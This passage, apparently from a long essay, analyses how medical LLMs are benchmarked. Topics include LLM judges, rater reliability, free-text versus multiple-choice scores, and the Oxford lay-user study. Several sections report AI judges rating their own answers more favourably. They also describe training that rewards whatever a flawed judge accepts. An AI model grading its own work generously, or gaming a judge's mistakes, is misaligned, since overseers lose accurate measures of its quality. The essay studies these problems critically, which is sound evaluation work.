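The stricter independent clinician approved 52% of these replies, while the four judges approved between 66% and 84%. The same clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges approved.

The other independent clinician approved 70%, and only the OpenAI judge was clearly more lenient. The clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.47, so it isn't clear who was right. The cuts were also crude, and many fell mid-word. The study is good evidence that judges can share a leaning, but weaker evidence of its size.

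The danger is greatest when the tested model and its judge share a bias. Suppose both tend to attribute chest tightness after dinner to heartburn. The model reassures the worried relative, the judge rates the reassurance as reasonable, and the score goes up. Repeating the test gives the same result, as does using a second judge with similar training. An earlier validation study may also miss the problem, because good average agreement between physicians and the judge across many models can hide poor agreement on this one. Physicians would have to review this model's answers to this kind of question to detect the error.

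Training can create such a match. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones and trained models on an LLM judge's verdicts about them. Training of this kind rewards a model for whatever the judge accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. The team evaluated the trained models with physicians' original criteria, which is a sensible precaution but helps less if the judge applying them makes the same mistakes.

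A simpler form of shared bias is a model's preference for its own answers. Philipp and colleagues compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with those of graders from other model families. Four of the five models graded themselves more favorably, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the figure from the other three judges was 30%. Using the other judges' figure moved GPT-5.5 from second place to third.

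Models can still overrate their own answers when they grade with a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points, although Llama models showed no strong preference. Using a judge from another company is an easy precaution, but it won't correct a bias that models from every company share.

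A physician and an automated grader can agree completely on a wrong score if they both follow a flawed criterion. Physicians adapting HealthBench for Japan found that one of its original criteria deducted eight points for desirable first-aid instructions, and that one rubric both rewarded and penalized stopping the same drug.

Finally, automated graders rarely express uncertainty by abstaining. Philipp and colleagues gave both physicians and automated graders that option. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine automated graders abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

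### How many graders are enough

Averaging several ratings of the same answer makes the result more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.43, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.86/1.43 = 0.60 for the average of two raters and 1.72/2.29 = 0.75 for the average of four. MedHELM's ICC of 0.43 is already for the average of two clinicians, so the same formula puts one clinician's reliability at only about 0.27.

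| Raters averaged | If 0.43 is for one rater | If 0.43 is for two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The second reading is the correct one for MedHELM, so reaching an ICC of 0.75 takes eight clinicians instead of four. The same arithmetic makes some high ICCs elsewhere less impressive. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports ICCs for a panel of five experts that range from 0.75, for instructions on how to take a medicine, to 0.94, for a Western diagnosis. The equivalent values for a single expert are about 0.37 and 0.76.

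Most studies use fewer raters than they need by these numbers. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers. Twenty-two had one or two raters, 25 had three to five, 21 had six or more, and three didn't specify. If one rater's reliability is 0.27, a panel of two has a reliability of 0.43 and a panel of five 0.65. These figures assume that everyone rates every answer, but larger panels often divide the answers among raters.

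More raters will not help if they are the wrong people to judge the answers or if they understand the question differently. Yang, Ko and Woo found that some studies asked clinicians whether an answer was easy for patients to understand, and that studies used "usefulness" to mean quite different qualities. The studies reported subjectivity more often than any other limitation.

### Does disagreement make the scores worthless?

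A benchmark whose graders split on more than a fifth of cases can still be useful for comparing models if the disagreement is random. A reliability of 0.27 is very poor for deciding whether one reply is safe, but comparing two models requires only their averages. If a single physician's rating is typically off by one point on a five-point scale, and the errors are independent, the average over 400 replies is typically off by only about 0.05 points (1/√400).

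With a budget for 1,000 ratings, rating 1,000 replies once gives a more precise average than rating 500 replies twice. Some replies still need a second rater, because otherwise nobody knows how much the raters disagree.

Averaging over more replies doesn't reduce a bias that all the graders share. If they all overrate reassuring replies by 0.3 points, the error is still 0.3 points whether they grade 400 replies or 40,000. Adding similar graders doesn't help much either. Philipp and colleagues tested combinations of automated graders, and their best group of five had a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. A score from a large benchmark with an automated grader can therefore have a narrow margin of error and still be too high.

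Disagreement also varies by model, so one overall figure can mislead. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two groups of physicians made 82,500 matching decisions about eleven models' answers. Macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models on which they agreed most, but in more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, so those two models' scores depend much more on which physicians graded them.

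Some disagreement among physicians is worth keeping. Suppose ten physicians read a reply about ibuprofen and five say that it should have asked about other medicines. Adding an eleventh physician and taking a majority vote would reduce this to "met" or "not met", and a model could gain or lose the points on that one opinion. The even split is more informative because it suggests that the user's message lacked an important fact. Borgohain and Mariathas propose keeping the full range of verdicts and reporting how models do on agreed and disputed cases separately. HealthBench's data can only partly support this. When two physicians disagree, they may hold different opinions, or one may have made a mistake, and it would take several more physicians per case to tell which.

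## Precision and realism when the same models take both kinds of test

Free-text tests resemble clinical work more closely than multiple-choice tests do, but their graders and criteria add errors. This trade-off is easiest to judge when the same models take both kinds of test.

### Ten systems at three levels of realism

In November 2026, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* compared ten systems on Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark with three levels. Eight are general-purpose models, and the other two, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, were built for medicine.

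The simplest level has 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations, each of which names the guideline. The middle level has 852 short scenarios, each with a clear clinical question and every fact needed to answer it. The most realistic level has 365 laboratory reports from real patients, which include irrelevant results, and the model has to work out what the problem is. One report comes from a patient with fatty liver disease, and a good answer assesses the risk of scarring.

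Physicians wrote weighted criteria for the two free-text levels. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, but an answer with any listed safety-critical error earns no points.

On the guideline questions, every system scored between 0.975 and 0.997. Scores on the free-text levels were much lower and more varied:

| System | Standard scenarios (rank) | Laboratory reports (rank) |
|---|---|---|
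| Baichuan-M4 | 0.658 (1) | 0.374 (2) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.453 (2) | 0.252 (7) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 (3) | 0.213 (9) |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 (4) | 0.345 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April preview | 0.378 (5) | 0.226 (8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.374 (6) | 0.313 (5) |
| OpenEvidence | 0.363 (7) | 0.447 (1) |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.322 (8) | 0.328 (4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August version | 0.318 (9) | 0.253 (6) |
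| Spark X2 | 0.292 (10) | 0.182 (10) |

The results on the guideline questions give almost no evidence about which system is best. The top system got seven more questions right than the bottom one. If ten equally good systems missed an average of four or five of the 319 questions at random, the gap between best and worst would typically be six or seven.

The rankings on the two free-text levels are also only weakly correlated. The rank correlation is 0.19, but with only ten systems the 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73. Leaving out OpenEvidence raises the correlation to about 0.35. It was the only system the team used through a website, and they did so in May 2026, before several of the other models had come out.

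### What the lower scores mean

The team warns that the levels differ in answer format, the information supplied and what earns credit, as well as in difficulty. The drop from about 0.98 to below 0.45 therefore does not measure the effect of realism.

On the laboratory reports, the systems earned an average of 77% of the points for picking out the relevant findings, 39% for calculations and 37% for applying the evidence to the patient. They earned only 17% for "evidence matching", which required an answer to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline. The prompt had asked only for an interpretation of the report, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose these points. Evidence matching accounts for 734 of the 2,277 criteria that earn points, or about a third.

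The team defends these criteria by arguing that a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is reasonable, but the score then partly reflects whether a model names sources without being asked. Rerunning the test with a prompt that requests sources would show how much this affects the score.

The systems also earned only 16% of the points for recommending next steps, which is harder to explain away. They usually noticed the abnormal results but seldom proposed the follow-up the physicians wanted. But no physicians took the test, so nobody knows what a good clinician would score.

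The automated grader, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, agreed closely with physicians. Three senior physicians judged 1,296 criteria on a DeepSeek model's answers to 159 laboratory reports. The grader's macro-F1 against their majority verdict was 0.930, and the physicians averaged 0.904 when the team compared each with the other two. Both scores are well above those for HealthBench, where the grader scored 0.709. Narrower criteria probably help, and a majority verdict is also a steadier standard than one physician's opinion. The check included no standard scenarios and only one model's answers, so it could not show whether the grader favours some models over others.

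Longer answers scored higher here too. When the team asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers, scores rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Adjusting for length did not change the models' ranking on the laboratory reports, but on the standard scenarios it moved Doubao, which wrote the longest answers, from second place to fourth.

### How a correlation of 0.83 can shrink

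Zheng and colleagues found a much closer link between the two formats. They estimated models' abilities with their adaptive multiple-choice test, then gave 34 of the models 141 free-text questions on medical knowledge from LLMEval-Med. Estimated ability correlated with the free-text scores at 0.829 when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 0.831 when Baichuan-M3 was. With 34 models, the 95% confidence interval for each correlation is roughly 0.68 to 0.91.

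Much of the apparent conflict with Med Evidence Bench comes from the choice of models. Zheng and colleagues' full group ranges from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which got 32% of the question bank right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 91%. Almost any medical test would rank o1 above the Qwen model. The systems in Med Evidence Bench are all recent and strong, so small differences and chance affect their ranking more.

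Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*. If r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the spread of ability in a narrower group divided by the spread in the full group, the expected correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r is 0.83 and the models' abilities are spread one third as widely, the correlation r′ falls to 0.44. The ten strongest models in Zheng and colleagues' study are even closer in ability, with a standard deviation of about 0.20 compared with 0.78 for all 38 models. This narrower spread would reduce the correlation to about 0.36.

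These figures are illustrative, not measured. Neither study tested the formula's assumptions that free-text scores rise linearly with ability and that their scatter around that line is the same at every level of ability.

The Medmarks results from Warner and colleagues fit the same pattern. Medmarks ranks models separately on tasks with an answer key and on open-ended tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first of 71 configurations on the tasks with a key and eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones. Among the eight models that appear in both the published top 12 for keyed tasks and the open-ended ranking, the rank correlation is about −0.14. The smallest models in the open-ended ranking still came last. One of the judges was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which may have helped the OpenAI models that took the first two places.

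The two kinds of test can also differ in content. Zheng and colleagues' free-text questions test medical knowledge, much as their multiple-choice questions do, so the correlation mainly shows what happens when the answer options are removed. In Med Evidence Bench, the task changes from recalling a guideline to finding a problem in a page of results. Models could rank differently on laboratory reports even if multiple-choice and free-text questions ranked them identically on knowledge.

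Zheng and colleagues overstate how strongly the correlation shows that their test measures medical knowledge rather than tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If hints in the options added 20 points to every model's score, the correlation would stay the same, because adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation. Every model lost accuracy in the experiments that removed the options, which is compatible with a correlation of 0.83.

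### Why percentages from different formats don't compare

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classified 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. They report scores of 84% to 90% on knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on practice tests, and conclude that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

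The conclusion may well be right, but these percentages are poor evidence for it because they come from different models and measure different things. The table also gives human scores where available. The human scores for MedQA and HealthBench come from Nananukul and Kejriwal and from Inspect Evals.

| Benchmark | What the percentage counts | Best model in the review | People |
|---|---|---|---|
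| MedQA | Correct choices from four options | 78.6% (GPT-4) | 87% (experts) |
| DiagnosisArena | Cases with the correct first diagnosis | 45.8% (o3-mini) | 20% (physicians) |
| MedAgentBench | Tasks completed in a simulated record system | 69.7% (Claude 3.5) | Not given |
| HealthBench | Points earned on a rubric | 60% (o3) | 13% (physicians without AI) |

Compared with people, the models did best on two of the tests that are supposed to show their weakness. DiagnosisArena uses difficult cases from leading medical journals, so a score of 45.8% is impressive. The physicians scored 13% on HealthBench partly because they wrote so little.

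Some of the review's figures are also inconsistent. In its detailed table, the best results on the four multiple-choice exams range from 61% to 79%, rather than from 84% to 90%, which leaves a much smaller gap. The table also lists 54.7% as the best result on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of safety and effectiveness. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that figure as the average safety score of six models, and the best model scored 91.2%. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are not directly comparable and say that they have low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks.

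The same model can get different percentage scores on different test formats. Suppose a model makes the right decision in every case but mentions only half of the points that a rubric lists. It would score 100% on multiple-choice questions about those decisions and 50% on the rubric. Both scores would be correct, and the 50-point difference would come from the change in format rather than a loss of ability.

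Comparisons are more reliable when the models and medical content stay the same and only the format changes. In one example the review cites, diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when the models read written case descriptions to 62.7% when they had to gather the information through conversation.

### General models against specialised clinical tools

In 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati replied that year that the benchmarks were too limited to show that clinicians get better answers from general-purpose models.

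Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had typed into OpenEvidence. For each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty read two answers without knowing which systems had written them, and chose the better one on five qualities or declared a tie. In total, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

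The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. These are the results for answers shown without citations:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also won on source quality, verifiability and completeness. Its lead was smaller, but still clear, on 187 questions from HealthBench.

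This test is more realistic than an exam because it used real questions and matched specialists, but its design favored OpenEvidence. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who presumably ask the kinds of questions it answers well. The company also sent out the surveys, and 52.3% of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. Graders without accounts also preferred it, though less strongly.

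Physicians spent a median of about two minutes on a submission, which was enough to judge whether an answer sounded right but rarely enough to check its facts. Their agreement with each other was also low, with a weighted kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for verifiability. Such random disagreement is more likely to hide a lead than create one, but a shared preference for OpenEvidence's style could create one.

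Answer length explains some of the results. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length does not explain its lead over them.

Feng and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to three LLM judges. The judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and pooling the three judges' verdicts did not bring the ranking closer to the physicians'.

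In this dispute, general models did better on standard benchmarks, but physicians preferred the specialised tool. Results on Med Evidence Bench were similarly split, with OpenEvidence ranking first on laboratory reports and seventh on standard scenarios. A fairer test would use questions from several services and have an independent group score the same answers by both benchmark criteria and physicians' preferences.

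The groups are also answering different questions. OpenEvidence is a finished product tuned for its users, while the models tested in other studies have had extra medical training. Warner and colleagues found that such models generally beat the general-purpose models they were built from. But in *BRIDGE*, the most versatile medical model, MedGemma 27B, ranked 14th of 95. Both results can be true because medical training can improve a model without making it better than a larger or newer one.

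### An error budget

Suppose one test has 525 multiple-choice questions and another has 525 free-text tasks, the same number as HealthBench Professional. If a model gets 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1/525), or 1.3 percentage points. If its free-text scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error of their mean is 0.3/√525, also 1.3 points. The 0.3 is an assumption, but it is consistent with the standard error that Inspect Evals reported for 250 HealthBench conversations.

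The choice of items therefore adds about the same error to both scores. The differences lie elsewhere:

| Source of error | Multiple choice | Free text | Do more items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which items the test includes | About 1.3 points | About 1.3 points | Yes |
| Random grading mistakes | Almost none | Part of the 0.3 | Yes |
| A grader that is too generous or too harsh | None | Often unknown | No |
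| Faults in the key or criteria | Wrong or disputed answers | Missing or badly weighted criteria | Only if they are random |

Suppose the free-text grader gives a model 3 points too many on average. This too is an assumption, and a modest one, since Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models overrated their own answers by 8 to 16 points. Combining the two errors as √(sampling error² + 3²) gives:

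| Free-text tasks | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 525 | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 2,100 | 0.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 8,400 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |

Using sixteen times as many tasks reduces the total error by only a tenth, so the money would be better spent on having physicians check the grader.

If a judge gives every model 3 points too many, the scores are wrong but the ranking stays the same. Wang and colleagues regraded the CSEDB answers with three other judges, and the rankings of the six models were identical or nearly so. But the scores differed by 0.23 to 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues call these differences small, although they are about a quarter of the scale. Differences in opposite directions may partly cancel out in a model's average. Errors that affect some models more than others, such as a judge's preference for its own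 answers, can change the ranking.

As on MedQA, a test with a small standard error can still separate models poorly. On Med Evidence Bench's guideline questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, but the ten systems' scores span only 2.2 points. On the laboratory reports, the standard error would be about 1.6 points if the standard deviation is again 0.3, but the scores span 26.5 points. The laboratory reports therefore separate the systems much better despite being less precise, although some of the spread may come from habits such as naming sources.

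This advantage comes more from difficulty than from the free-text format. Warner and colleagues found that the multiple-choice questions in MedXpertQA were about as hard for models as the difficult subset of HealthBench, with an average score of about 24%. Hard questions with an answer key can therefore distinguish between strong models without a grader, though they don't show how a model would advise a worried relative.

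### Short answers and evidence-linked criteria

Several test designs are meant to keep some of the precision of an answer key while requiring more than a multiple-choice letter. The simplest is to ask for a short answer, such as a drug, a dose or a diagnosis. The model gets no options to choose from, and the grader has little to interpret.

Med Evidence Bench offers some evidence that this works. On criteria about calculations, the automated grader's macro-F1 was 0.968 and the physicians averaged 0.962. On criteria about whether an answer applied the evidence correctly to the patient, the figures fell to 0.848 and 0.801. A number in a free-text answer can evidently be almost as easy to mark as a multiple-choice letter. However, the question must have one right answer without its options, which ruled out about a quarter of the Spanish exam questions that Arias-Duart and colleagues rewrote.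 A short answer such as "call an ambulance" also leaves out the explanation that might persuade someone to call one.

Linking grading criteria to evidence makes the marking of long answers easier to check. Med Evidence Bench links each medical criterion to its source passage, so the team can look up which criteria a new guideline affects, though it has not yet tried this with a real update. An AI agent checks that the passage supports the criterion and applies to the patient, and physicians review its findings. This agent and the grader both run on gpt-oss-120b, so both could misread the same passage.

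A link to a guideline can justify a criterion but not its weight. Guidelines don't specify how many points a reply should lose for failing to name its source, and the penalty the team chose had a large effect on the scores.

### Separate safety scores

CSEDB reports safety and effectiveness separately because an average can hide a dangerous mistake. It has 2,069 free-text questions across 26 clinical departments, and 32 specialists revised them and set the standards for a good answer. Seventeen of its measures concern safety, such as spotting a lethal drug interaction, and 13 concern effectiveness, such as planning follow-up. Each measure has a weight from 1 to 5, based on how serious the consequences could be.

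The six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness, and did 13.3% worse on high-risk questions than on ordinary ones. MedGPT did best, scoring 15.3% higher overall than the next model. It is made by the Chinese company Medlinker, which also employs the paper's first author. On HealthBench Consensus, a benchmark from outside the company, MedGPT led DeepSeek-R1 by only 0.902 to 0.893. Scores on that benchmark are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a large lead, but MedGPT's advantage still needs to be confirmed on a test that Medlinker did not write.

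Even weighted scores let good answers make up for a dangerous one. A model that fails a question about a lethal interaction, weighted 5, but gets full marks on five questions weighted 3 each would score 15/20, or 75%. In Med Evidence Bench, one safety-critical error cancels all of an answer's other points. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, suggest recording such errors with a separate flag beside the ordinary grades, but have not yet tested whether raters would use it consistently.

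Safety scores can also measure different things. The ten systems in Med Evidence Bench averaged 97.6% on safety, far above the 54.7% in CSEDB. Med Evidence Bench deducts points only for errors on a list, so a vague answer can score well. Many CSEDB questions require the model to notice a danger and respond to it.

CSEDB also measures rare but serious failures with *worst at k*, the expected score of the worst answer among k attempts at a question. Each model answered 60 questions ten times. When k was 10, MedGPT's score fell by about a third, DeepSeek-R1's fell to about 0.4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell below 0.1. A model that gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time has a 40% chance of giving at least one in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even though its average score still looks good. The team deliberately used a temperature that allows varied answers, and most models were steadier at a lower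 one.

CSEDB's separate scores make a safety problem visible, but they are only as reliable as the grading behind them. On 411 scoring criteria for cancer cases, its automated grader had a macro-F1 of 0.601 against physicians, who scored 0.625 against one another.

### Mixed suites

A suite with several task formats can show where a model's abilities differ. MedHELM covers 121 clinical tasks with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Warner and colleagues criticise it because much of its data is restricted, so other researchers can't repeat the results. Their own suite, Medmarks, uses only public benchmarks, which anyone can run but which are more likely to be in models' training data. A suite could include both restricted and public data and report the results separately.

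The disadvantage of a mixed suite is that people may be tempted to combine everything into one score. In Med Evidence Bench's overall score, the guideline questions count for 8.3% of the available points, the standard scenarios for 48.9% and the laboratory reports for 42.8%. These shares depend on how many criteria each level has and how the physicians weighted them, not on how often clinicians do each task. OpenEvidence comes second overall with 0.449, just ahead of Kimi-K3 with 0.446, but it ranks first on the laboratory reports and seventh on the standard scenarios, which test answers to short, well-defined questions. A hospital that wanted help with only one of these tasks would learn more from the ranking for that task than from the overall score.

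## Whether either kind of score predicts help for real users

A benchmark score measures how well a model answers prepared questions, but a real user, such as someone with a bad headache, has to write the question, read the reply and decide what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Few studies have checked whether such users make good decisions with models that score well.

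### The Oxford study

The most direct test is a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Three doctors had prepared ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

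Participants answered two questions about each scenario. The first asked whether they needed self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The second asked which medical conditions they had considered, and an answer counted as correct if at least one condition matched the doctors' list.

The team randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as that of the National Health Service (NHS). Each group supplied 600 responses. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

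| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No significant difference from model users |

On their own, the models named relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on average and the right course of action in 56.3%. The 47% figure for the control group comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. It is consistent with the paper's finding that this group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with a chatbot (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). People across all four groups chose the right course of action 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious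 the situation was.

In its public summary, the team concludes that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with chatbots. The results support this for naming conditions, but the chatbots made no measurable difference to people's decisions about where to seek care, which matter more to a patient.

### Where the information was lost

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of people's conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The average is about 26 percentage points lower than when the models were given the full scenario. A larger drop, of at least another 34 points, came between the conversation and the person's final answer.

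The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of which were on the doctors' list. People's final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of which were on the list. Picking suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so the conversations gave people very little help in telling good suggestions from bad ones.

To see what had gone wrong earlier, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message left out facts that the model needed, though in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Because the sample was only 30 of 1,800 transcripts, the true share of incomplete openings could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

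The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the person supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case. In one conversation, a model recommended that a British participant call part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Two people described the haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

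Some people asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully say. The relative who asks whether Dad can take an antacid is also asking a closed question. A benchmark can include that question and grade the reply, but it can't measure whether the relative then calls an ambulance.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. One matching condition was enough for a correct answer, so longer lists had a better chance, and models tend to write longer lists than people do. The gap was much smaller, about 13 points, on the course of action, where each answer was a single option. The matching rule also applied to the control group, so it doesn't explain why people with chatbots did worse than people without them.

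### Did matched exam questions predict the results?

The team then tested whether MedQA scores could have predicted these failures. They scored each model on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the ten scenarios. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they paired the model's accuracy on the relevant questions with the success rate of people who used that model in that scenario.

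The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in all 30 pairs for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for the course of action. That comparison doesn't mean much because the formats differ, but the two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Those pairs show that a high exam score doesn't guarantee success for users. The missing correlation is weaker evidence, partly because the 30 pairs are not independent. The same ten scenarios appear three times, and whatever made a scenario confusing for users of one model probably confused users of the others too. If the observed correlation is zero, 30 independent pairs would give a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.36. Ten would give −0.63 to 0.63, which includes fairly strong correlations.

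The exam scores were also noisy. Only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage, so one lucky answer on tinnitus raises a model's score by 17 points. Such random error pulls a correlation towards zero. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the models' true scores vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a typical score has a standard error of 8 points. The expected correlation would then be about 0.39, even if the users' results were measured perfectly.

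Most importantly, the pairs differ mainly in their scenarios. Developers and hospitals use exam scores to choose between models, but three models are far too few to show whether the one with the best score helps people most. The Oxford study therefore shows that MedQA scores did not predict which situations people would struggle in, but it leaves open whether they predict which model is more helpful. It also didn't include a rubric-based test such as HealthBench, so it offers no evidence on whether scores on such tests predict any better.

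### Simulated patients

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow, and many developers use a language model to play the patient instead. Bean and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-4o that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and giving it one of their scenarios. GPT-4o then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for 300 conversations.

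The simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their answers also varied much less than those of real people given the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either all ten times or not at all.

To test prediction, the team fitted a line relating people's scores to the simulated patients' scores across the ten scenarios for each model:

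| Model consulted | Slope for course of action | Slope for naming conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

A slope of 0.33 means that where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people scored about 3 points higher. The paper calls this weakly predictive, but the slope does not measure how strongly the two scores are correlated. Simulated scores that jump between 0% and 100% will produce a shallow slope even if they rank the scenarios correctly. If the margins are 95% intervals, as elsewhere in the paper, the three slopes for the course of action correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. These are uncertain because each is based on ten scenarios, but they suggest that the simulation was a passable guide to where people would choose the wrong service. The simulation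 did not predict how well people would name conditions.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that a stronger model may not play a more convincing patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real and simulated behavior for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

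Companies still test medical AI on simulated patients. In August 2026, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues reported such a test of Verily's symptom-guidance product in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, and described it as a step before prospective clinical use. That seems a reasonable use of the method. A product that fails with a cooperative simulated patient is unlikely to do well with a frightened real one, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will help real users.

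### Objections to the Oxford study

The models alone could name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks. Newer models would help users more if they asked better questions and gave clearer advice, but higher exam scores wouldn't show that they do. Better knowledge could help more with choosing a course of action, which the models alone got wrong almost half the time.

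A second objection is that the participants were acting as patients. They earned £2.25 and had no pain, no fear and nothing at stake, so some may have put in little effort. They also couldn't check for symptoms that the scenario didn't mention. But unlike real patients, they had a written description of their illness that included the relevant facts. It is hard to say whether these differences made the results better or worse overall.

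The control group could use the web, which makes the comparison more useful because someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot can usually use a search engine instead. However, this means the study can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help. The control group may also have had an advantage because the answer key used British services and many in the group consulted the NHS website.

### Has the gap narrowed?

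Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford design with 2026 models. The closest candidate is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, the trial randomly assigned lay people to use DeepSeek or a search engine, and also compares them with the model alone and with doctors. Its results do not appear to be public yet.

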